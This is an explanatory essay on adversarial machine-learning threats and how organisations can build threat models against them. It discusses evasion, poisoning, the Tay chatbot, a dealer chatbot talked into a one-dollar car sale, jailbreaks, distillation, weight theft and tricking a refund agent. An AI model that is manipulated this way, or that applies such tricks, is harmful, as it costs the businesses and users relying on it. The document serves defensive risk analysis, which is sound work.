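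In the best-documented possible case, Russian forces covered the wings of some of their bombers with car tyres, as satellite images showed in 2023. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Some modern missiles compare images from their sensors with stored images of the target, and tyres would interfere with that comparison.

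If this was the purpose, the tyres were an attack on machine recognition, since a human analyst can easily see that the object is an aircraft with tyres on it. If the tyres for one aircraft cost $1,000 and the aircraft is worth $100 million, they only need to reduce the chance of losing it by one in 100,000 to be worth the money. A commander could therefore reasonably use them without any evidence that they work. But Moore's remark is an opponent's informed interpretation. Russia hasn't explained the tyres, and some observers thought they were meant to protect the wings from small drones.

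The evidence about which attacks would work is better. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes a US military test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a system to detect approaching people by watching Marines walk around. The eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a tree. A human guard would have noticed a moving box. As with the phishing pages, nobody needed to compute anything. However, this was an exercise, so the Marines risked nothing by failing.

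Armies also use inflatable tanks and wooden missile launchers, but these decoys are meant to deceive people as well, so they aren't specific to machine learning. Both sides in a war have good reason to keep quiet about a trick that works against a particular model, because the attacker wants to use it again and the victim doesn't want to reveal the weakness. The scarcity of reports is therefore less informative in war than in almost any other field.

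### Hospitals as a test of the theory

Researchers have repeatedly shown that small changes to a medical image can make a model give the wrong diagnosis, but reports of anyone doing this to a patient are lacking. If vulnerability determined who is attacked, hospitals should have suffered many such attacks by now. The lack of reports is easier to explain if attackers choose targets for the payoff, because they would then need a way to gain from the wrong diagnosis.

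Samuel Finlayson and colleagues proposed a motive for attacking medical models in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). Doctors and hospitals in the United States send claims to insurers, which use software to help decide what to pay. Many providers already choose the diagnosis and procedure codes that pay best, and some submit false ones. If an insurer used a model to check the evidence for a claim, a provider would profit from evidence that the model accepts.

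Their examples involve images, patient notes and billing codes. A skin doctor could alter a picture of a harmless mole so that a model labels it as cancer, which would justify payment for removing it. Rewording a patient's notes could change a model's estimate of the risk of drug abuse. A provider could get a rejected claim accepted by listing several related conditions separately instead of using the code that covers them all.

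Raff and colleagues reply that criminals who attack hospitals mainly use ransomware, because attacking a model takes a lot of effort for little benefit. They also repeat that someone with access to a patient's scan could more easily change the written record.

This reply is convincing about outside attackers but doesn't fully answer the argument about billing. A doctor who submits a claim creates the picture and the notes, so they can alter both without breaking in. Ransomware would shut down the doctor's own clinic, so it isn't an alternative. The doctor could instead write a false diagnosis, which is easier, but that may fail if the insurer's model also checks the picture.

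Suppose a clinic submits 2,000 claims a year worth $300 each, and the insurer's model rejects 200 of them. If the clinic rewords its claims so that half of the rejected ones are accepted, it gains $30,000 a year. This takes little effort, because the clinic can learn what works from its own past claims. The penalty depends on whether the claims are true. An altered image is evidence of fraud, and a doctor who is caught may lose their licence, but a clinic that only chooses among accurate descriptions risks very little. The payoff theory therefore predicts that providers will adjust words and codes long before they alter images, even though most of the experiments concern images.

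American insurers and providers have long recorded extra diagnoses to get higher payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. They are gaming a fixed payment formula, not a machine learning model. As insurers replace fixed rules with models, the same people could attack the models with almost no change in their behaviour, so it would be hard to tell when the attacks began.

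The lack of reported attacks on diagnostic models fits the payoff theory better than it fits the idea that weak models attract attackers. It isn't strong confirmation, because ransomware is unusually visible. Criminals have to tell the hospital about a ransomware attack to be paid, while a clinic that misleads an insurer's model hopes nobody will find out. Comparing the number of reports would therefore exaggerate the difference, even if both attacks were common.

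### Carmakers and robotaxi companies

Driver-assistance systems in cars provide a similar test, and a successful attack on them could do much more harm. Researchers have used a strip of tape to make these systems misread speed limits, stickers on the road to make them change lane, and projected figures to make them brake. These demonstrations go back to at least 2018, and some used real cars.

The vehicle incidents in Atherton's list of recent additions to the database, by contrast, give companies good reasons to test their vehicles but are not evidence of attacks. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into a flooded road, onto light-rail tracks and into closed construction zones, and one from Zoox crossed into the opposite lane. The titles of these incidents describe mistakes in difficult surroundings and don't mention anyone trying to deceive the car.

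Thieves don't attack the cars' vision systems because a crash earns no one money, except perhaps an insurance fraudster, who can stage one with a human driver. Someone who wants to hurt a passenger can throw a stone from a bridge, which takes no knowledge of the model and works on every car. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign also can't choose the victim, because most passing cars will have other systems or an attentive driver.

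Protesters have different incentives. In 2023, activists in San Francisco who objected to robotaxis found that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet made it stop and stay there. They published videos and encouraged others to do the same. The attack passes the replacement test, since a human driver would get out and remove the cone. It cost almost nothing, worked on many vehicles, and attracted attention because it was so visible. A cone is simpler than the methods in the research literature, where attackers who want to stop a car project images or design stickers.

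The cones are a little evidence that attackers' incentives affect how likely an attack is, because the only well-known group that repeatedly disabled these cars by exploiting how they respond gained from the disruption itself. They also show that a narrow definition can hide attacks, since someone who searched only for altered images would conclude that nobody attacks autonomous vehicles.

### Tay and attacks for amusement

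Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day. By then Tay had posted tens of thousands of messages, some racist or praising Hitler. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness in the chatbot.

Tay learned from its conversations, but it would also repeat a sentence if a user told it to. Some of the worst messages came from this feature, which doesn't require machine learning. The attack was therefore partly poisoning and partly abuse of a badly chosen feature, and nobody outside Microsoft can say exactly how much damage each did.

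The users got amusement and an audience, but no money, and they could see immediately from Tay's replies what worked. Microsoft's fame increased the reward, because embarrassing a well-known company attracts far more attention than embarrassing an unknown one. The same model inside a company's internal help desk would not have attracted this group.

Raff and colleagues note that Microsoft let its chatbot Tay update itself from live messages without anyone's approval. Having a person review new data and new versions before release would have prevented most of the harm, and would have cost much less than the scandal or a hardened model. Review works well here because the attackers wanted a quick public result, and would probably have lost interest if each attempt took a week to have any effect.

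People still try to manipulate more recent chatbots that don't learn from their users. In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in California persuaded its chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. The dealer didn't deliver the car, but the visitor gained publicity because millions of people read the story. An organisation that puts a chatbot on a public website should expect such attempts even if the bot controls nothing of value.

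### How to read an absence of reports

When no attacks on a type of organisation have been reported, there may have been none, or the victims may have missed them or kept quiet about them. The AI Incident Database can't be used to tell which, because it relies on public media reports. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* gives this reliance as a reason why the true number of incidents is probably higher.

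The less likely an attack is to become public, the less we can infer from a lack of reports. Suppose insurers notice 5% of the attacks on their claims models and publicise one in ten of those, so that 0.5% of attacks are reported. The chance of no reports in a year would be about 90% if there were 20 attacks, and 37% if there were 200. A lack of reports would therefore be almost no evidence that such attacks are rare.

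Anyone can see a cryptocurrency bot's transfers, so suppose that half of all thefts from these bots become public. If there were five in a year, the chance that none was reported would be only 3%, so a year without reports would be good evidence that such thefts are very rare. Thefts from public bots and pranks on chatbots also appear common in the collections partly because their victims can't hide them.

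Confidential records would show how many attacks organisations detect but don't make public. Insurers that cover cybercrime see claims that never reach the press, and regulators can require companies to report incidents. If 50 banks confidentially told a regulator about 30 attacks on their fraud models, and newspapers had described only one, under-reporting would largely explain why so few attacks are publicly known. If the banks reported none, either they had missed the attacks or there had been none.

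An organisation can check a random sample of its model's decisions to find attacks it would otherwise miss. Raff and colleagues recommend this because it gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that could be attacks. If a bank closely examines 3,000 random payments and finds no disguised theft, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below about one in 1,000. A bank that handles ten million payments a month could still have almost 10,000 attacks among them. The logs of the phishing detector described earlier couldn't provide such a limit because the sample has to be random, and the researchers looked only at pages for which the detector's result was uncertain.

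The limit also assumes that the examiner can recognise an attack. To test this, the bank could have staff add 100 disguised payments without telling the examiner. If the examiner finds 40 of them and has also found two real attacks, there were probably about five real attacks. If the examiner finds none of the 100, a failure to find real attacks is not evidence that there were none. The estimate could be too low or too high, because real thieves may be better or worse at disguising payments than the bank's staff.

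An examiner who finds a suspicious input may still be unable to tell whether it was a deliberate attack. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for better forensic methods, and point to early work on tracing a poisoned model's behaviour back to the data that caused it.

To show that there are no attackers, investigators have to look at criminals as well as victims. If nobody on criminal forums sells tools or advice for misleading insurers' models, while ransomware tools are plentiful and cheap, there is probably little demand. Court records and seized computers can show which methods offenders considered. The most useful evidence may come when a defender blocks an easier method. If a bank stops most telephone fraud and attacks on its fraud model then increase, criminals had left the model alone because they had better alternatives. If careful audits of the model find no increase, the thieves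 have probably moved to another bank or another kind of crime.

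## How to build a threat model for a particular organisation

Because so many attacks never become public, an organisation learns little about its own risk from the cases reported elsewhere. It can learn more by working out who would want to attack its models and what else those people could do. The analysis has six steps:

1. List every model and what it decides or holds, including models inside software that the organisation has bought.
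2. For each model, name the people who would gain if it made a particular error or leaked something.
3. List the other ways those people could get the same thing.
4. Estimate their access to the model, the cost of attacking it and the likely gain.
5. Rank the attacks by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.
6. Choose defences, and consider how the attackers would respond to them.

An organisation that asks who would gain from an attack before asking which attacks are possible drops models such as the canteen forecast at step 2, and has more time for models such as the bank's fraud model.

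Insiders and business partners are easy to overlook at step 2. The bank will remember card thieves, but it may forget the shop owner who wants doubtful payments approved, or the manager whose bonus depends on how few payments the model blocks. The manager needs no technical skill to have the model retrained on data that makes it block fewer payments.

At step 4, the quantities to estimate are those in the payoff formula. Access needs a separate entry for each part of the system, because practitioners surveyed in 2023 gave outsiders much less access than research papers usually assume. For the fraud model, the entry might record that an attacker can submit a few payments per stolen card and see only whether each goes through, not the score, the rules or the training data.

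At step 5, ranking attacks by likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by harm. If a prank on the bank's website chatbot has a 90% chance of happening this year and would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $900. If a poisoning attack on the fraud model has a 2% chance and would cost $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000, so poisoning deserves more of the budget even though the prank is far more likely.

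Many of the defences at step 6 leave the model unchanged. Raff and colleagues suggest making people register with a payment card before they can query a model, which sets a minimum cost for every attacker. Retraining the model every three months shortens the useful life of an attack. An organisation can also cryptographically sign each training example together with its label, so that any later change to either is detectable. This would stop a clerk from relabelling stolen payments as legitimate, but not a gang that makes months of harmless payments through its own shop, because those examples are already malicious when they arrive and nobody alters them afterwards.

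### What the published methods add

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful at step 4, because it links each attack to the capabilities it requires. An attacker might control the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or might only be able to send queries. For poisoning, it also matters whether the attacker controls the labels. A bank can use these requirements to rule out attacks. For example, an attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data must also control a later input to trigger it, so someone who can only tamper with old records can't use a backdoor.

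The taxonomy contains little about motive. It defines an attacker's objective as the security property the attack violates: availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse added for generative models. A thief who gets a payment approved and a protester who makes the same model look foolish both violate its integrity, but they gain different things and would respond differently to a defence. Vassilev and colleagues also do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

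NIST, the institute that published the taxonomy, covered computer systems in general in its earlier *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The guide separates the chance that someone attempts an attack in a stated period from the chance that the attempt does harm. If a bank estimates these at 80% and 25% for the coming year, the chance of a harmful attack is 20%. Each organisation decides how to combine its own ratings, and NIST warns that the results are often imprecise and depend on subjective judgements.

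The guide also describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a defence by waiting, choosing another target, adding resources or changing their method. These four responses are a useful checklist for step 6. For example, a bank that makes its fraud model harder to evade can ask which response would be cheapest for a card thief.

NIST bases the chance of an attempt on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each rated from very low to very high. The intent scale covers how much disruption the adversary wants and how much they worry about detection, but not what they gain. Its three highest ratings all involve a foothold or presence in the victim's systems, which a card thief never needs. On the targeting scale, a thief who looks for easy victims among banks in general would rate "low", or 2 out of 10, even if an attack on a large bank were almost certain. NIST expects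 organisations to adapt the scales, so a bank could replace the intent rating with an estimate of the attacker's payoff.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) comes closer to doing this. Jack Jones developed it for ordinary information security, and the Open Group, an industry standards body, now maintains it. The analyst estimates how often attackers come into contact with a system, the probability that they act, the probability that they succeed and the resulting loss. The probability that they act depends on how valuable the target looks to them, how much effort the attack would take and the risk of being caught. These factors are close to the terms of the payoff formula, though FAIR has no separate factor for the attacker's alternatives.

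FAIR analysts usually enter ranges and let a computer draw many combinations from them. If between 20 and 60 gangs a year consider a bank and between 5% and 20% of them act, the bank faces between 1 and 12 attacks a year. If half of them succeed and each success costs between $100,000 and $500,000, the yearly loss is between $50,000 and $3 million. The bank can see from this wide range how uncertain the estimate is, which it couldn't see from a single figure.

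Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, automated much of the assessment for attacks on machine learning. The owner of a system chooses one attacker, then answers questions about the system, the attacker's access and the damage that different failures would do. A program scores each attack, roughly as follows:

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

Feasibility combines the answers about the conditions the attack needs. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems, and the impact comes from the owner's answers about damage.

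One of Shapira and colleagues' test systems ranks product reviews on a shopping site, and the attacker they chose poses as a buyer and can post reviews. Posting variations of a review to see which ranked best scored highest, at 5.98. Practising on a substitute model scored 5.59, while slowing the system down and copying the model both scored below 3. They then assumed that the owner had hardened the model, cutting the success rate of evasion to 30%. The top score fell to 1.80, and slowing the system down became the highest-ranked attack.

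A site owner with no training in the subject could use this list to decide what to test first. But Shapira and colleagues use "likelihood" to mean the chance that an attack succeeds if the chosen attacker tries it. Their formula doesn't include what the attacker gains, so motive affects the ranking only through the owner's choice of attacker. An owner who chooses someone with no reason to attack will still get a ranked list of threats.

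The scores are also hard to compare between organisations. The program rescales feasibility against the easiest and hardest attacks in the list, so the easiest attack on a very secure system may get the same feasibility score as the easiest attack on a weak one. The printed impact formula also contradicts its description. It multiplies terms of the form 1 − severity, so the result falls as the damage increases. Subtracting the product from 1 would give the intended behaviour.

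The owners of six real systems broadly agreed with the rankings, and three experts rated the rankings' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. However, the experts had seen the rankings before they judged them, and nobody compared the scores with real attacks. The experts also asked for a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring could detect an attacker who sends many.

### Four organisations compared

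The table applies the steps to four typical organisations. A real one would have many more models and would need a row for each.

| Organisation and model | Who gains from an error or leak | Their main alternatives | Likeliest attack on the model | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, fraud model | Card thieves | Deceiving customers by telephone, stealing passwords | Evasion with ordinary-looking payments | Both kinds |
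| Hospital, image classifier | Few outsiders, perhaps someone making a false claim | Ransomware, changing the written record | Altering an image to support a claim | Ordinary attacks |
| Frontier AI developer, language model | Rival developers, states, users who want forbidden output | Building a model, using another company's, stealing the weights | Jailbreaks and distillation | Both kinds |
| Small retailer, customer-service agent | Dishonest customers, pranksters | False refund claims, stolen cards | Talking the agent into a refund or discount | Ordinary attacks |

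Evasion ranks first among the bank's threats because every customer can submit payments and a successful attack earns the attacker money immediately. Poisoning is slower and less certain. A competitor of the bank's software supplier might want to copy the model, but the supplier would bear most of that loss. The bank should still expect to lose a lot to ordinary fraud.

A hospital might use a classifier to mark urgent scans so that a doctor reads them sooner. Outsiders have little reason to alter a scan when ransomware pays better. But an altered scan could cause severe harm, so the hospital should make sure that a doctor eventually reads every scan, including those the model classifies as normal. It should also list its other models. Raff and colleagues point out that hospitals may use machine learning to detect fraud in payroll and in the invoices they pay. Those models control money, so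 they are probably more attractive targets than the image classifier.

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the **frontier developer**'s model at almost no cost, and several rivals have reportedly distilled such models at scale. Both attacks are close to certain in any given year. The developer should rank them according to whose losses it counts, since distillation mostly hurts its own business, while a jailbreak may help a user harm other people.

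The developer also has to protect its weights. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort potential thieves into five tiers by the operations they could carry out:

- Tier 1: amateurs with up to about $1,000 to spend.
- Tier 2: professional opportunists with up to about $10,000.
- Tier 3: criminal syndicates and insiders with up to about $1 million.
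- Tier 4: standard operations by the leading state cyber organisations, with up to about $10 million.
- Tier 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with up to about $1 billion.

The tiers help a developer decide which thieves its security must stop, and the RAND report defines five matching levels of security. But the tiers measure attackers' capacity and not their motive, so the developer still needs steps 2 and 3 to judge how likely attackers in each tier are to attempt theft. A state that could mount a tier 5 operation may prefer to distil the model for a few million dollars if the copy is good enough. A criminal syndicate could perhaps steal the weights but would have to find a buyer.

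Most of the developer's risk of losing its model weights comes from ordinary computer security attacks. The RAND report lists 38 ways to gain access to the weights, in nine categories. The first two categories, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Picking AI's Brain*, are running unauthorised code and using existing credentials, neither of which requires a weakness in the model. A later RAND report covers the know-how behind a model, which is harder to protect than the weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories.

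The **retailer**'s agent can refund up to $50 without approval. A customer who spends ten minutes, worth $5, trying to trick the agent loses $2.50 on average if the trick works 5% of the time. Falsely claiming that a $50 parcel never arrived takes a minute, worth perhaps $1, and earns $29 on average if it works 60% of the time. That lie would also work on a human clerk, so it is an ordinary attack. Even if someone published wording that made the agent pay out half the time, copying it would earn about $24 on average, less than the lie. Pranksters are more likely to attack the agent itself, because they want an amusing screenshot rather than money.

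The retailer can't harden a model that belongs to its supplier, but it can limit what the agent can do. A cap on refunds protects it even against tricks that nobody has invented yet. The retailer should probably spend most of its security budget on backups, passwords and payment fraud.

### When a hardened model pays for itself

Of these four organisations, the bank has the most reason to consider a hardened model, which resists evasion but is usually less accurate on normal inputs. Raff and colleagues give a simple way to weigh this benefit against the lost accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An error on a normal input counts as a loss of one unit, and a successful attack as a loss of k units.

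They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. In their equation, attacks fool the hardened model only as often as normal inputs do. The expected cost per input is then

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

hardened model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the shared term gives

kp(A − z) = (1 − p)z

The left side is the loss from attacks that hardening prevents, and the right side is the cost of the extra errors on normal inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

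z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The general equation in the published paper is missing a z, so it doesn't lead to this formula, but the paper's result for k = 1 agrees with it. For a model that is 95% accurate and an attack rate of 1%:

| Cost of an attack relative to a normal error (k) | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 percentage points |
| 10 | 8.7 percentage points |
| 100 | 47.7 percentage points |

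Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't harden their models, based on the case of k = 1, in which the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. They acknowledge that k can be much higher. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, or a court can order repayment, while a thief may have moved the money abroad. Lending to the thief could therefore cost orders of magnitude more than lending to the honest borrower, which makes the case for hardening much stronger.

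The result for k = 100 shouldn't be taken literally, because it implies that the bank could accept a model that is wrong more than half the time. If that model blocked half of all honest payments, customers would leave, and each error would cost far more than when errors were rare. Accuracy also combines two errors with very different costs, blocking an honest payment and approving a stolen one, so a bank should estimate them separately.

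The assumptions about success rates favour hardening. In the experiments by Richards and colleagues described earlier, outsiders without the target's data succeeded at most about a third of the time. If 33% of attacks fooled the ordinary model and 5% fooled the hardened one, the acceptable loss at k = 10 would fall from 8.7 points to 2.8.

Hardening also costs money. Raff and colleagues estimate that it can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a company pays this again whenever it retrains. Let D be the extra cost per prediction, and suppose that every error, whether or not an attacker caused it, costs c. Break-even then requires

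c(1 − p)(1 − A) + cp = D + c(1 − A + z)

The left side simplifies to c(1 − A + pA). Subtracting c(1 − A + z) from both sides gives c(pA − z) = D, or

c = D / (Ap − z)

Raff and colleagues state this result, but it doesn't follow from their third equation, which subtracts the hardened model's losses from attacks instead of adding them. If all errors cost the same and z is at least as large as Ap, hardening can't pay for itself, however expensive errors are.

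If A is 95%, p is 1% and z is half a percentage point, Ap − z is 0.0045. If ordinary training costs $1,000, hardening costs 100 times as much and the company retrains every quarter, the extra cost is $396,000 a year. A bank that scores 120 million payments a year would pay about a third of a cent per payment, so hardening would be worthwhile if an error cost more than about 73 cents. A company that makes one million predictions a year would pay about 40 cents per prediction, so an error would have to cost at least $88. Hardening therefore suits organisations that use one model at very large scale, or suppliers that can spread the cost over many customers.

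### A grid of attacks and attackers

The same paper rates each type of attack by how much the attacker knows about the model:

| Attack | Minimal knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Copying the model or extracting its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

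"Realistic" attacks are those an attacker could reasonably expect to succeed, so a hardened model would be an important defence. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the organisation has been negligent. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but existing techniques can largely prevent them without a hardened model. "Impractical" attacks need so much information that getting it would not be worthwhile for the attacker.

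Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic because the attacker only has to submit inputs and see the results. They doubt that poisoning is worth the effort if it means changing large amounts of data. They recommend differential privacy against leaks of training data. This method, which the US Census Bureau, Google and Microsoft have all used, adds randomness so that the output depends very little on any one person's record.

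The grid is a reasonable starting point for a company that has never considered the question, though Raff and colleagues say it describes the average company rather than any specific one. The ratings are also their own judgements rather than measurements, and some fit the evidence badly. The distillation campaigns show that copying a leading language model can be attractive and hard to stop. Differential privacy doesn't solve this, because it hides individual records, while a distiller wants the model's general abilities. Raff and colleagues themselves expect it only to slow such theft.

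Full knowledge of the model is also less rare than the last column implies. Many companies build products on models that anyone can download, so an attacker may already have most of the parameters. The grid has no row for prompt injection, so it is almost no help to the retailer with its agent.

Their advice on who should act is more specific. They single out three classes of organisation for which hardening should be a primary concern:

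- those that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks;
- successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products;
- governments and the companies that supply them.

They advise these organisations to assess each model, harden those at highest risk and change the surrounding processes. The bank belongs to the first class and the frontier developer to the second. The third class is too broad to use without the earlier steps, because it would include both a public hospital's image classifier and a ministry's canteen forecast. A better test for a public body is whether a particular state or criminal would gain from an error in the model.

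### Working with an uncertain attack rate

The break-even formula treats p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed, but p depends on the defences, as Cox's objection to such calculations implies. If hardening deterred every thief from attacking the bank, then with k = 10 and p = 1%, the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise from 8.7 points to 10.1. The change is small because the formula already assumes that the hardened model stops nearly all attacks.

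The calculation changes more if the thieves target the bank's customers instead. If half of the thieves succeed by telephone, and the bank loses as much from each theft as before, hardening prevents only half the loss and the acceptable reduction in accuracy is 5.1 points.

Few organisations know p, even without any response from attackers, but the random audits described earlier can give an upper bound. If an audit of n randomly chosen inputs finds no attacks, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because the chance that the inputs include no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n.

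The break-even formula shows how large the audit needs to be. Rearranged, it gives the attack rate at which hardening starts to pay:

p = z / (k(A − z) + z)

If hardening lowers accuracy by two percentage points and k is 10, this rate is about 0.21%. If the bank audits 1,400 payments and finds no attacks, it can put p below that rate and could decide against hardening. If the examiner recognises only 40% of disguised thefts, the bank needs to audit about 3,500 payments to reach the same conclusion. The audit covers only the period when the payments were made, so it can't rule out an attack that begins later.

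An organisation that can't carry out an audit can still calculate with ranges. If p lies between 0.1% and 2%, k between 5 and 20, and A is 95%, the acceptable loss of accuracy is between 0.5 and 27.5 points. Hardening that lowers accuracy by 0.3 points would be worthwhile anywhere in that range, before counting the training bill, and hardening that lowers it by 30 points never would be. If the loss is 3 points, the decision depends on the estimates, so it would be worth paying for better ones.

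A threat model also goes out of date. NIST recommends choosing the factors that most affect the result, monitoring them and reassessing when they change. For a machine learning system, the most important factors are usually who can access it and how much it is worth to an attacker. A company should repeat the analysis when it opens an internal model to customers, gives an agent a new tool, starts training on data from the public or learns that someone has published an attack on a similar product.

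Raff and colleagues add that a model can become a more likely target as an organisation strengthens its ordinary security, because attacking the model may eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore recommend that companies at least include hardening their models in their long-term plans.

Changing a single setting could make the retailer's threat model out of date. If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $500 and the agent doesn't check the refund against the order, the published trick would earn about $249 instead of about $24. Falsely claiming that a $50 parcel never arrived would still earn $29, so dishonest customers would now make more money by attacking the agent.
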